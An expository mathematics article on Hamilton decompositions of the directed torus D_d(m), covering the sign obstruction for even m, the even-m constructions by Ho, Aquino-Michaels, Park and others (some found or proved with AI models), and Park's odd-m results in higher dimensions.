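Suppose i is the coordinate that changes four times. Two changes of i in a row would undo each other, so i changes on every second step. The other four steps take the pair (j, k) once around a square, changing j and k alternately. Since i changes between each of these steps and the next, both changes of j happen at one value of i and both changes of k at the other. One such cycle is 000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101, 001 and back to 000, where j changes only when i = 1 and k only when i = 0. There are two choices for the value of i at which j changes and two directions of travel, which gives four such cycles. The same count for j and k gives twelve in all.

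Suppose that three Hamiltonian cycles together use every arc once. Eight arcs change i, and each cycle contains four or two of them, so exactly one cycle contains four. The same is true of j and k. Call the three cycles A, B and C, where A changes i four times, B changes j four times and C changes k four times.

- A uses all four edges along which i changes.
- B changes i only at one value of j, once with k = 0 and once with k = 1.
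- C changes i only at one value of k, once with j = 0 and once with j = 1.

All three cycles use the edge along which i changes, at B's value of j and C's value of k. That edge has only two arcs, so two of the cycles share an arc. This contradicts the assumption, so D_3(2) has no Hamilton decomposition.

### The sign of a colouring

For larger even m, the obstacle is the sign of a colouring, which is the product of the signs of its three colours. Each colour is a permutation of the vertices, and a permutation has sign +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. A cycle of L vertices takes L − 1 swaps, so a permutation of N vertices that consists of c cycles has sign (−1)^(N − c).

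Park proves that a two-colour exchange never changes this product. Suppose we exchange colours 0 and 1 along a chain of L vertices. Before the exchange, the colour-0 arc from each vertex in the chain ends at the same vertex as the colour-1 arc from the next vertex in the chain. After the exchange, the arc from the next vertex to that shared endpoint has colour 0.

Following the new colour 0 is thus the same as moving one vertex back along the chain and then following the old colour 0. Following the new colour 1 is the same as moving one vertex forward and then following the old colour 1. Each of these moves is a cycle on the L vertices of the chain, with sign (−1)^(L − 1). The exchange multiplies the signs of both colours by this number, so their product does not change. Colour 2 keeps all its arcs. If an exchange covers several chains, we can apply the argument to one chain at a time.

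For example, let m = 4 and start from the obvious colouring. The line k = 0 in layer 0 consists of 000, 130, 220 and 310. If we exchange colours 0 and 1 there, colour 0 follows this route:

000, 010, 110, 210, 310, 320, 020, 120, 220, 230, 330, 030, 130, 100, 200, 300, and back to 000.

Before the exchange, these 16 vertices formed four separate cycles of colour 0. The exchange reduces the number of colour 0 cycles from 16 to 13, so the colour's sign changes from (−1)^48 = +1 to (−1)^51 = −1. Colour 1 also goes from 16 cycles to 13, so its sign changes too, and the product of the signs is still +1.

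For m = 4, a Hamiltonian cycle has 64 vertices and sign (−1)^63 = −1, so the product of the signs of three such cycles is −1. The obvious colouring, with 16 four-cycles per colour, has product +1. The same mismatch occurs for every even m, because m³ − m² is even and m³ − 1 is odd. Park concludes that no sequence of two-colour exchanges leads from the obvious colouring to a Hamilton decomposition when m is even. For odd m, both m³ − m² and m³ − 1 are even, so both products are +1 and this obstacle does not arise.

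This covers all three rules for odd m in the tables above. Each special layer in Reitbauer's and Park's tables, and every layer in Claude's, has two rows that differ only in which coordinates two of the colours take: the two colours exchange them. The condition that separates the rows depends on the remaining coordinate, so the exchange runs along complete lines, and each line is a closed chain.

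Reitbauer's rule, for instance, takes four exchanges. In layer 0 we exchange colours 1 and 2 everywhere, then colours 0 and 1 on the line j = m − 1. In layer m − 1 we exchange colours 0 and 1 everywhere, then colours 1 and 2 on every line except j = 0. When m is even, all these rules have product +1, and so does any rule we can make from them by further exchanges.

### Counting the surplus cycles

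The sign also limits how close such a colouring can come to a Hamilton decomposition. If the three colours have C cycles in total, the product of their signs is (−1)^(3m³ − C), which equals (−1)^C for even m. Any colouring reachable from the obvious one by two-colour exchanges therefore has an even number of cycles, whereas a Hamilton decomposition has three.

Park uses the cycle excess, the number of cycles beyond one per colour. In three dimensions this is C − 3, where C is the total number of cycles. A Hamilton decomposition has excess 0. When m is even, every colouring reachable from the obvious one has odd excess, so none of them is a Hamilton decomposition.

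We can count the cycles for m = 4 from the return maps:

| Colouring for m = 4 | Cycles of colour 0 | Cycles of colour 1 | Cycles of colour 2 | Total | Cycle excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious colouring | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 | 45 |
| After the exchange on the line k = 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 42 | 39 |
| Claude's rule | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Park's rule for odd m | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Reitbauer's rule | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

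Every total is even. Reitbauer's rule has the smallest excess that the sign allows.

### Reitbauer's rule when m is even

Reitbauer's rule has excess 1 for every even m from 4 upwards. In the rule from *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, only colour 1 needs m to be odd, so colours 0 and 2 are still Hamiltonian cycles when m is even.

Under colour 1, as before, each return lowers j by 2. It also raises i by 1, but only if it started with j = 2 or j = m − 1. When m is even, j therefore has the same parity at every return, so colour 1 forms at least two cycles.

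Colour 1 consists of exactly two cycles. The even values of j include 2 but not m − 1, so i goes up once in the m/2 returns it takes to bring j back to its starting value. Bringing i back as well takes m such rounds, or m²/2 returns, which is enough to pass through every pair with even j. The odd values of j include m − 1 but not 2, so i again goes up once per round, and these pairs also form one cycle. Each return takes m steps, so each cycle has m³/2 vertices.

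At m = 4 the successive pairs (i, j) in layer 0 are as follows:

| Values of j | Pairs (i, j) at successive visits to layer 0 |
|---|---|
| Even | (0,0), (0,2), (1,0), (1,2), (2,0), (2,2), (3,0), (3,2), back to (0,0) |
| Odd | (0,1), (0,3), (1,1), (1,3), (2,1), (2,3), (3,1), (3,3), back to (0,1) |

One entry in the table can be checked against the rule by following colour 1 from 022, where (i, j) = (0, 2). Colour 1 raises k, then j twice, and then i, because j is now 0. The route 022, 023, 033, 003, 103 returns to layer 0 at the pair (1, 0), as in the table. Each row contains eight pairs and each return takes four steps, so the two cycles have 32 vertices each.

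It is tempting to look for one more exchange that would join these two cycles. Such exchanges exist, but each one does damage elsewhere. In layer 1, the line k = 1 consists of 001, 131, 221 and 311. If we exchange colours 0 and 1 on this line, colour 1 becomes a single cycle of 64 vertices. From (0, 0), its visits to layer 1 are now at the pairs

(0,0), (1,1), (2,3), (2,1), (3,3), (3,1), (0,2), (1,0), (1,2), (2,0), (2,2), (0,3), (0,1), (1,3), (3,0), (3,2),

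which are all 16. But colour 0 has broken in two. One part is the short cycle 001, 011, 111, 121, 221, 231, 331, 301, and the other contains the remaining 56 vertices. The total is four cycles, as before.

### Rearranging three colours at once

The sign argument excludes one way of reaching Hamilton decompositions for even m, but it does not rule out the decompositions themselves. Stappers found some by computer, and all of them must have product −1.

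To change the product, we have to rearrange all three colours together in a way that does not break down into two-colour exchanges. A small example outside the grid shows how this can work. Suppose two vertices, b and c, both have arcs to the vertices x, y and z, coloured like this:

| Vertex | Colour 0 goes to | Colour 1 goes to | Colour 2 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | x | y | z |
| c | y | z | x |

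If b and c trade their rows, the arcs stay the same and each of x, y and z still receives the same colours from this pair. Each colour changes by one swap, so all three signs change, and so does their product. This would not work with colours 0 and 1 alone, because colour 0 leads from b and c to x and y, while colour 1 leads to y and z.

In the directed torus, no two vertices have the same three out-neighbours, so a rearrangement of this kind has to involve more vertices. For m = 2, no such rearrangement is possible. The arcs that leave layer 0 run once along each of the cube's 12 edges, and a colouring must divide these edges into three sets of four, with no two edges in the same set sharing an endpoint. Up to renaming the colours, there are only four ways to do this. We can give each direction its own colour, or we can keep one direction whole and exchange the other two colours on one of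 the two faces perpendicular to it. Two-colour exchanges are enough to get from any of these four colourings to any other. The same holds for the arcs that leave layer 1.

Every colouring of D_3(2) can therefore be reached from the obvious one and has product +1. Three Hamiltonian cycles of eight vertices would have product −1, so D_3(2) cannot be split into three Hamiltonian cycles. This gives another proof of Aubert and Schneider's result.

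For even m from 4 upwards, the grid is large enough to allow the required sign change. Park's rule for even m from 6 upwards changes the sign in layer 0, where it uses all six ways of assigning i, j and k to the three colours. Two-colour exchanges could produce all its other layers. In more dimensions, the sign obstacle persists for even m only when the number of colours is odd. The signs of an even number of Hamiltonian cycles multiply to +1, which matches the obvious colouring.

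## Three-dimensional constructions for even m

By 3 March 2026, Stappers and Claude had a program that could find a decomposition for a single even m within seconds, but it had to search again for each new m. Four people or teams found general rules for even m between March and September.

### Ho's rule for m from 8 upwards

Ho Boon Suan generated the first general rule with GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, and sent it to Knuth on 4 March. The rule covers every even m from 8 upwards. Knuth reports that Ho tested it for all even m from 8 to 200 and for random even values between 400 and 2000.

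The rule uses the obvious colouring in every layer except m − 2 and m − 1. In layer m − 1, colours 0, 1 and 2 raise k, j and i respectively if i is m/2 − 1 or m/2, and j, k and i otherwise. Layer m − 2 is more complicated. For most values of i, it differs from the obvious colouring at only two values of j. But the four values of i from m/2 − 2 to m/2 + 1 account for 27 of the 39 lines in the table for this layer, and some of those lines depend on whether m is a multiple of 4. The table does not make sense for m = 6, because m/2 − 2 is then 1, and i = 1 has its own lines.

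GPT-5.4 Pro wrote the 14-page *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles*, dated 6 March. Its method is easiest to see for colour 1. In an ordinary return to layer 0, colour 1 raises j m − 1 times and k once. So i stays the same, k goes up by 1, and without exceptions the route would close after m returns. The exceptions in layer m − 2 let the route leave for the next value of i, but only after it has visited every vertex of layer 0 with the current one. For m = 8, the route takes the values of k in this order:

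| i | Values of k at successive visits to layer 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Each line contains all eight values, and the last line leads back to i = 0, k = 0. The return map of colour 1 is therefore a single cycle of 64 pairs. For larger m, only the four middle values of i have an unusual order, and all the others run from 0 to m − 1.

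Colours 0 and 2 are harder. Colour 2 normally raises i by 1 per return and keeps j fixed, so we treat the vertices of layer 0 with the same j as a row. The route leaves row j = 0 at three places, i = m/2 − 2, m/2 − 1 and m/2, and each departure starts a separate trip through the other rows. The three trips enter a typical row at neighbouring points. Two of them move on to the next row after a single return, while the third first passes through all the remaining points, so together they visit each point of the row exactly once.

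The trips could still return to row 0 in an order that closes the route too early, so the proof tracks the order of the three trips from row to row. Each typical row rotates this order, three middle rows each swap two of the trips, and the rule for the last two rows depends on whether m is a multiple of 4. For m = 8, the route visits the points of row 0 in the order i = 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, so it is a single cycle. Colour 0 has three trips of the same kind, through rows with constant k.

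### Aquino-Michaels's shorter rule

In the 6 March revision of his note, Knuth calls Aquino-Michaels's rule for even m elegant and considerably simpler than Ho's, but does not print it. Aquino-Michaels put the rule and the paper *Completing Claude's cycles* in a public repository called "residue". *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* (2026) cites version 1.0.0 of that paper, archived on Zenodo.

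*STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes the construction as a compact set of local rules with several exceptional cases at the boundaries. The paper reports that a computer check confirmed the construction for side lengths up to 2000, but that it came without a proof for all even m. The proof was not easy, despite the simple rules, because the exceptional cases affect one another and a proof must control their combined effect for every m at once.

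### Park's Route E

Sanghyun Park's paper on the directed 3-torus, also from March, gives a rule for even m from 6 upwards and proves it. Park calls the rule "Route E". It changes the obvious colouring only in layers 0, 1 and 2. When m leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 6, the complete rule is as follows, with each vertex of layer 0 given by its pair (i, j):

| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises |
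|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = 1 and 1 ≤ i ≤ m − 3; also (0, 0) and (m − 1, 2) | j | i | k |
| s = 0 | k = 0 and 1 ≤ i ≤ m − 3; also (0, 1) and (m − 1, 0) | i | k | j |
| s = 0 | i = 0 and j ≥ 2; also (1, 0) | k | j | i |
| s = 0 | (m − 2, 1) | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | (m − 2, 2) | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | anything else | j | k | i |
| s = 1 | i = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = 1 | i is anything else | k | i | j |
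| s = 2 | j = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = 2 | j is anything else | i | j | k |
| all other s | none | i | j | k |

Most of layer 0 follows the "anything else" row. The 3m − 1 exceptions lie along the three lines j = 1, k = 0 and i = 0, with corrections where the lines end or meet. They make up 17 of the 36 vertices for m = 6, but only 305 of 10,404 for m = 102.

**The ordinary return.** If a route meets no exception, colour 0 raises j, k and i in the first three layers, colour 1 raises k, i and j, and colour 2 raises i, j and k. In the other m − 3 layers, each colour keeps raising its usual coordinate. The total changes are:

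| Colour | Change in i | Change in j | Change in k | Difference that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +1 | +1 | k − j |
| 1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | i − k |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | i − j |

Two coordinates increase together, so their difference stays constant. Without exceptions, the route would stay on one diagonal of layer 0 and close after m returns. As in the odometer, one of the rising coordinates is the fast wheel and the difference is the slow wheel, which moves only when the route reaches an exception. Park calls the exceptions in the return maps "defects". They lie on a fixed number of lines plus a few isolated points, however large m is.

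**The exceptions for colour 2.** From the rule we can work out what each return does to a pair (i, j) of layer 0. For colour 2, the result is the same for every even m from 6 upwards:

| Pair at the start of the return | Change in i | Change in j | Change in i − j |
|---|---|---|---|
| j = 1 and i is not m − 1; also (m − 1, 2) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| k = 0 and i is not 0, 2 or m − 1; also (m − 1, 0) | 0 | +2 | −2 |
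| i = m − 1 and j is not 0 or 2; also (0, 0) | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| j = m − 1 and i is not 1 or m − 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| (2, m − 2) | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| anything else | +1 | +1 | 0 |

For example, take m = 6 and the vertex 213, where j = 1. In layer 0, colour 2 raises k instead of the usual i. It then raises j in layer 1 and k in the other four layers, so the route is 213, 214, 224, 225, 220, 221, 222. The pair (i, j) goes from (2, 1) to (2, 2), so i changes by 0 and j by +1, as in the first row of the table.

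**A second reduction.** Park applies the return map idea again within layer 0, looking only at the m pairs with j = 0. From each pair, we follow the route until j is next 0 and record the new value of i and the number of returns taken.

The return map is a single cycle if the trips lead through all m values of i before any value repeats and their lengths add up to m². The first condition means that the route makes all m trips before it closes. These trips take m² returns in total, so the route visits m² different pairs, which is all of them.

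**Colour 2 for m = 6.** The six trips for colour 2 are:

| Start | Pairs (i, j) visited | Next pair with j = 0 | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,0), (2,1), (2,2), (3,3), (3,5) | (5,0) | 5 |
| (5,0) | (5,0), (5,2), (5,3), (0,3), (1,4), (2,5) | (4,0) | 6 |
| (4,0) | (4,0), (5,1), (0,1), (0,2), (1,3), (2,4) | (3,0) | 6 |
| (3,0) | (3,0), (4,1), (4,2), (4,4), (5,5), (0,5) | (2,0) | 6 |
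| (2,0) | (2,0), (3,1), (3,2), (4,3), (5,4), (0,4), (1,5), (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5) | (0,0) | 12 |

The starting values of i run 0, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 and then return to 0, and the lengths add up to 36. Colour 2 therefore visits every pair once and is a Hamiltonian cycle. The last trip takes 12 returns instead of the usual six because the route jumps from (1, 5) to (1, 1), so j skips 0. This table differs from Park's proof in one place. For m = 6, the proof's trace from (4, 0) goes through (5, 2) instead of (0, 1), but both versions continue to (0, 2), so the result is the same.

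**Colour 2 for every even m.** A trip that starts at i = 3 or above normally meets four exceptions, which change i − j by −1, −2, +1 and +1, not always in that order. The trip that starts at i = 4 meets only three, which change i − j by −1, +1 and −1. The total is −1 in both cases, so the next trip starts one value lower. All these trips take m returns.

The trips from the three smallest values are different. The trip from 0 leads to 1 after one return, the trip from 1 leads to m − 1 after m − 1 returns, and the trip from 2 leads to 0 after 2m returns. The starting values therefore run through 0, 1, m − 1, m − 2, …, down to 2. The total number of returns is 1 + (m − 1) + 2m + (m − 3)m = m². This proves that colour 2 is a Hamiltonian cycle for every even m from 6 upwards.

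**Colours 0 and 1.** For these colours Park looks at the pairs with k = 0 instead of j = 0. For m = 6 the trips are:

| Colour | Values of i at the starts of the trips, in order | Returns in each trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 | 1, 11, 5, 9, 5, 5 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 1, 8, 9, 9, 8, 1 |

The lengths again add up to 36 in each row. For larger m, the typical trip raises the starting value by 2 for colour 0 and by 3 for colour 1. A few special values at the ends of the range connect the resulting sequences.

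For a third of the even side lengths, the steps of 3 do not join all the values into one cycle. Under colour 1, the trip from 0 leads to 2, those from m − 3, m − 2 and m − 1 lead to 1, 0 and 3 respectively, and all others add 3. If m leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 6, the four exceptions join the values into one cycle. If the remainder is 4, the values split into three cycles. For m = 10, these are 0, 2, 5, 8; 1, 4, 7; and 3, 6, 9.

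**The repair when m leaves remainder 4.** For these side lengths, Park gives a second version of the rule for layer 0. It differs from the first only by swapping colours 0 and 1 at the m + 1 vertices with (i, j) = (1, 1), (1, 2), …, (1, m − 1), (2, m − 1) and (2, 0). These vertices form one closed chain, so the repair is a two-colour exchange. Such an exchange can't turn the obvious colouring into a decomposition when m is even, but here the rest of the rule has already given the colouring the right sign.

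Before the exchange, colour 1 has three cycles and colours 0 and 2 have one each. Afterwards, each colour has one cycle. For m = 10, colour 1 now takes its starting values in the order 0, 2, 5, 1, 3, 9, 7, 4, 6, 8. Colour 0's order also changes, to 0, 8, 5, 9, 1, 4, 3, 7, 2, 6, and colour 2 is unchanged.

The whole chain has to change. Park shows that if the rule keeps only the changes at (1, 1) and (1, m − 1), trips from two different starting values lead to the same place, so the colours are no longer permutations.

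The repair adds another line of exceptions for each of colours 0 and 1, which makes their proofs the longest part of the paper. For colour 0, the argument that joins the sequences has separate cases for remainders 4 and 10 on division by 12. Park asks whether one can read the order of the trips directly from the positions of the exceptions and so avoid most of these cases. The paper comes with scripts that check the formulas by running Route E for individual side lengths, but the proof does not depend on the scripts.

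### A decomposition for m = 4

Route E does not cover m = 4, and Park gives a separate table for this grid, rearranged here by layers. Each entry lists the coordinates that colours 0, 1 and 2 raise, in that order, so *kji* means that colour 0 raises k, colour 1 raises j and colour 2 raises i.

| (i, j) | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | kji | ijk | jki | ikj |
| (0,1) | kji | kij | ikj | jki |
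| (0,2) | kij | kji | jki | ijk |
| (0,3) | kij | kji | jik | kij |
| (1,0) | kji | jki | kji | jki |
| (1,1) | kij | ijk | jik | ikj |
| (1,2) | kij | kji | jki | ikj |
| (1,3) | kji | kij | ijk | kij |
| (2,0) | kij | ikj | ikj | kji |
| (2,1) | kij | jki | kji | ijk |
| (2,2) | kji | jki | kji | jik |
| (2,3) | kji | jik | jik | ijk |
| (3,0) | kij | ijk | jki | ikj |
| (3,1) | kji | kji | jki | ikj |
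| (3,2) | kji | kij | ikj | kij |
| (3,3) | kij | kji | kij | jki |

From 000, colour 0 raises k and reaches 001, which is in layer 1 at the pair (0, 0). It raises i there, then k at 101 and j at 102, and comes back to layer 0 at 112. Continuing in this way for each colour gives the following visits to layer 0, with each pair written as two digits:

| Colour | Pairs ij at successive visits to layer 0 |
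|---|---|
| 0 | 00, 11, 31, 32, 12, 13, 33, 30, 02, 03, 10, 22, 20, 01, 21, 23 |
| 1 | 00, 22, 13, 11, 32, 30, 01, 23, 21, 02, 10, 12, 20, 31, 03, 33 |
| 2 | 00, 21, 03, 20, 11, 33, 01, 12, 30, 02, 10, 32, 22, 31, 13, 23 |

All 16 pairs occur in each row before the route returns to 00, so the three colours are Hamiltonian cycles of 64 vertices.

In layer 0, colour 0 always raises k, but the other three layers each use all six ways of assigning the coordinates to the colours. Those three layers have no lines of exceptions like those of Route E, and no rule for larger m is apparent from the table.

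### A second short rule, and which proof was missing

Michael Brenner, Honghao Lin, Vahab Mirrokni and David Woodruff later found another short rule for even m, which they describe in *Simple even-case constructions in Knuth's cycles and their Gemini-generated proofs*, released in the "knuthCycles" repository. Lin and colleagues discuss the work in their September 2026 paper on Stellar Colosseum, a Google system that uses many runs of a language model to plan, write and criticise long proofs. The system drafted a 46-page proof for Aquino-Michaels's rule and a 75-page proof for the new one. Ho's rule is more complicated, but its proof is only 14 pages long.

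Knuth announced on 6 March that the even case was settled. His problem asks for some general decomposition, so one proved rule is enough to answer it. When the September paper says that a rigorous proof for arbitrary even m "remained open" after Aquino-Michaels's computer check, it means a proof that Aquino-Michaels's particular rule continues to give three Hamiltonian cycles beyond m = 2000.

The existence question was settled by 6 March, because GPT-5.4 Pro's proof covers every even m ≥ 8 and Stappers had already found decompositions for m = 4 and m = 6 by computer. Later that month, Park's paper gave a second proof for every even m ≥ 4, without using Ho's rule. The drafts from Stellar Colosseum add proofs for two simpler rules, but the existence result does not depend on them.

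| Construction | Even side lengths | Computer tests | Proof for every m in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | 8 and above | All from 8 to 200, and random values from 400 to 2000 | 14 pages, by GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Aquino-Michaels | General rule for even m | Up to 2000 | 46-page draft, by Stellar Colosseum |
| Park, Route E | 6 and above | Scripts for individual m | In Park's paper |
| Park, separate table | 4 only | Complete check of all three cycles | The check is the proof |
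| Brenner, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff | General rule for even m | None reported by Lin and colleagues | 75-page draft, by Stellar Colosseum |

Route E covers m = 6 and the table above covers m = 4, but Ho's rule covers neither. Neither Knuth nor Lin and colleagues give the smallest side length for which Aquino-Michaels's rule works, and Lin and colleagues do not give one for the newer short rule either. The symmetric construction in Park's May 2026 paper on equal-side tori covers both m = 4 and m = 6.

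## Higher dimensions when m is odd

When m is odd, D_d(m) splits into d Hamiltonian cycles in every dimension d ≥ 2. Sanghyun Park proved this in May 2026, after separate papers on dimensions 5 and 7. In June he gave a much shorter second proof that builds the grid up from a single coordinate.

As in three dimensions, each colour's return map must be a single cycle, now through all m^(d−1) vertices of layer 0. The number of vertices grows quickly with d. D_11(3) has 177,147 vertices, and each of its eleven cycles must visit all of them.

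### Two dimensions

Under the rule for the square grid given earlier, the first colour raises i only in layer 0, and the second raises i in all the other layers. In layer 0, the value of i alone determines the vertex. The first colour's return map adds 1 to i, and the second's adds m − 1, which is −1 modulo m. Both 1 and −1 are units modulo m for every m, so both colours are Hamiltonian cycles.

Claude found this solution in its third exploration, before it introduced layers. It described one cycle as m − 1 steps in one coordinate followed by one step in the other, repeated m times, and called the pattern "serpentine". Knuth was impressed that it gave the pattern for general m.

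A rule that depends only on the layer cannot work beyond two dimensions. Every return map is then a fixed shift of layer 0, and repeating any shift m times leads back to the start. Each cycle of the return map therefore has at most m vertices, but layer 0 has m² vertices in three dimensions and m³ in four. The rule must therefore distinguish between vertices within at least one layer.

### Composite dimensions

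Splittings in some higher dimensions follow from those in lower ones. We can regard a vertex of D_4(m) as a pair (v, w) of vertices of the square grid D_2(m). Every arc of D_4(m) then moves either v or w along an arc of one of the two Hamiltonian cycles that the square grid splits into.

The first cycle has m² vertices, which we can number from 0 to m² − 1 in the order of the cycle. Each arc that moves v or w along this cycle raises the number of v or w by 1 modulo m², so these arcs form a copy of D_2(m²). The two-dimensional rule splits this copy into two cycles of m⁴ vertices each. The arcs along the second cycle give two more in the same way, which makes four Hamiltonian cycles of D_4(m).

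In the same way, decompositions of D_a(m) and D_b(m^a) give one of D_ab(m). *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* credits this result to another of Park's papers. Since m^a is odd whenever m is, the known solutions in dimensions 2 and 3 settled dimensions 4, 6, 8 and 9 for odd m. The method cannot produce a prime dimension, so the first gap was dimension 5.

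### Dimension 5

Park (2026) closed this gap in April in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus*. The coordinates are x₀ to x₄. For odd m ≥ 5, colour 0 raises x₃ in layer 2, x₄ in layer 3, and x₀ in every other layer except layer 1. In layer 1 we subtract 1 from x₄, so that the five coordinates add up to 0, and look at which of them are now 0. Exactly four zeros are impossible, because the fifth number would then be 0 too. This leaves 27 possible sets of zeros, and a table gives the coordinate to raise for each set. For instance, colour 0 raises x₀ if there are no zeros and x₄ if the fourth coordinate is the only zero.

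The other four colours follow from colour 0 by rotating the coordinates and then shifting the whole grid by a fixed amount, so only one colour needs a proof. By contrast, none of Knuth's 760 rules in three dimensions has a full rotational symmetry.

Park checks that the table gives every vertex of layer 2 exactly one incoming arc of colour 0, so that no two arcs of this colour lead to the same vertex. The check covers infinitely many grids but is finite, because the table's effect depends only on whether each coordinate is 0, 1, −1 or something else.

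The return map is harder to follow than in three dimensions. As with Route E, Park divides the route into trips between visits to a small set of vertices. Here the set consists of the m(m − 1) vertices of layer 1 at which colour 0 raises x₂. For m = 5 there are 20 trips:

| Value of x₂ at the start | Returns in each trip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 15, 30, 40, 40 | 125 for each value |
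| 4 | 113, 4, 4, 4 | 125 |

Each trip raises x₂ by 1. After five trips x₂ is back at 0, and x₁ has moved to the next of the values 1, 2, 3, 4. All 20 trips therefore join into one cycle. Their lengths add up to 625, the number of vertices in the layer, so the cycle visits every vertex.

The grid with m = 3 has only layers 0, 1 and 2, which is too few for this schedule. Park uses a slightly different schedule for that case and prints the resulting cycle of 81 vertices in full.

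The construction did not extend to seven dimensions because both the table and the trips are specific to five coordinates. Seven coordinates have 121 possible sets of zeros, and any table found by a search would require working out the trips again.

### Dimension 7

For dimension 7, Park found a method that needs no such table when m is at least 7. We again subtract the layer number from the last coordinate. We record the adjusted last coordinate, the sum of the last two coordinates, and so on up to the sum of the last six. Raising the original last coordinate by 1 leaves all six sums unchanged. Raising the coordinate before it lowers the first sum by 1, raising the one before that lowers the first two sums by 1 each, and so on, until raising the first coordinate lowers all six.

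Let r be the position of the first running sum that equals 0, or 6 if there is none. The method uses seven rules:

| Rule | Running sums it lowers |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| Δ | The first r |
| a, for a from 2 to 6 | The first a if r is less than a, otherwise the first a − 1 |

For example, if r = 3, rules 0, Δ, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 lower 0, 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 sums respectively. The seven rules always use each of the seven outgoing arcs exactly once, and each rule is a permutation from one layer to the next. In every layer, we assign each colour a different rule.

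Whether a colour is a Hamiltonian cycle then depends only on how many times it gets each rule during one return, not on their order. Its number of 0s must be a unit modulo m, and so must its number of a's minus its number of Δs for each a from 2 to 6. This follows from the same odometer argument, now with six wheels. The first running sum changes on every step except those with rule 0. Each further sum is a slower wheel, and its total change during a full round of the earlier ones is, up to sign, one of these differences.

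The search for seven cycles thus becomes a search for a table of numbers in which every row and column adds up to m. Here is Park's table for m = 7:

| Rule | Colour 0 | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 | Colour 4 | Colour 5 | Colour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule Δ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
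| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Colour 0 gets rule 0 in one layer, Δ in two and rule 6 in four. A classical theorem on matchings shows that such a table splits into seven layers, with a different rule for each colour within a layer. Three more tables, whose entries grow with m, cover all larger odd side lengths.

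The method cannot work for m = 3 or m = 5. Every colour needs rule 0 at least once, because the number of 0s must be a unit, and each layer gives rule 0 to only one colour. Seven colours therefore need at least seven layers, more than these grids have. Park found solutions for both grids by computer, with return maps that run through 729 and 15,625 vertices. He had the solutions checked in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

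Eleven dimensions looked even harder. A table based on zeros would have to cover more than two thousand sets, and according to the paper on dimension 7, the proof would probably need trips within trips.

### The first proof for all dimensions

Park nevertheless proved the theorem for all d later in May, without a special table for dimension 11. According to Park's summary, the proof starts from dimensions 2, 3, 5 and 7, multiplies dimensions as described above, and adds a step from dimension b to dimension 2b + 1. The seven-rule method also generalizes to d rules when m is at least d, and the new step handles smaller m.

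These results cover every dimension. Products of 2, 3, 5 and 7 give every dimension up to 10. Above 10, each even dimension is twice a smaller one and each odd dimension is one more than twice a smaller one, so 12 and 13 both come from 6. But checking D_23(3) requires going back through D_11(3) to D_5(3) and its printed list of 81 vertices.

### Splitting a coordinate

The second proof replaces all of this with one operation, which Park applies d − 1 times. It begins with a grid that has a single coordinate x and m vertices, with d parallel arcs from each x to x + 1. Each of the d colours takes one of these arcs at every vertex, so each colour forms a Hamiltonian cycle. All d cycles follow the same route from 0 to m − 1 and back to 0.

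When a coordinate x has a parallel arcs, with a at least 2, we replace x with two coordinates u and v such that u + v = x modulo m, and leave the other coordinates unchanged. Half of the a arcs, rounded down, now raise v, and the rest raise u. For d = 3, the numbers of parallel arcs go from (3) to (2, 1) to (1, 1, 1), which gives the grid D_3(m). For d = 7, they go from (7) to (4, 3) to (2, 2, 3), and after six splits all seven are 1.

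Each old vertex becomes m new ones, one for each value of v, since u must equal x − v. We call these m vertices the stack above the old vertex. To colour the new grid, we select half, rounded down, of the a colours that raise x at the old vertex. At every vertex in the stack, the selected colours raise v and the rest of the a colours raise u. A colour that raises some other coordinate at the old vertex still raises it throughout the stack. Every arc in the new grid then has exactly one colour.

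### When a lifted cycle stays whole

Raising either u or v by 1 raises u + v by 1, so in the new grid a colour visits the stacks in the same order as its old cycle visited the old vertices. If the old cycle had N vertices, the colour returns to its first stack after N steps, but not necessarily to the same vertex. Over those N steps, v goes up by k, the number of old vertices at which we selected this colour.

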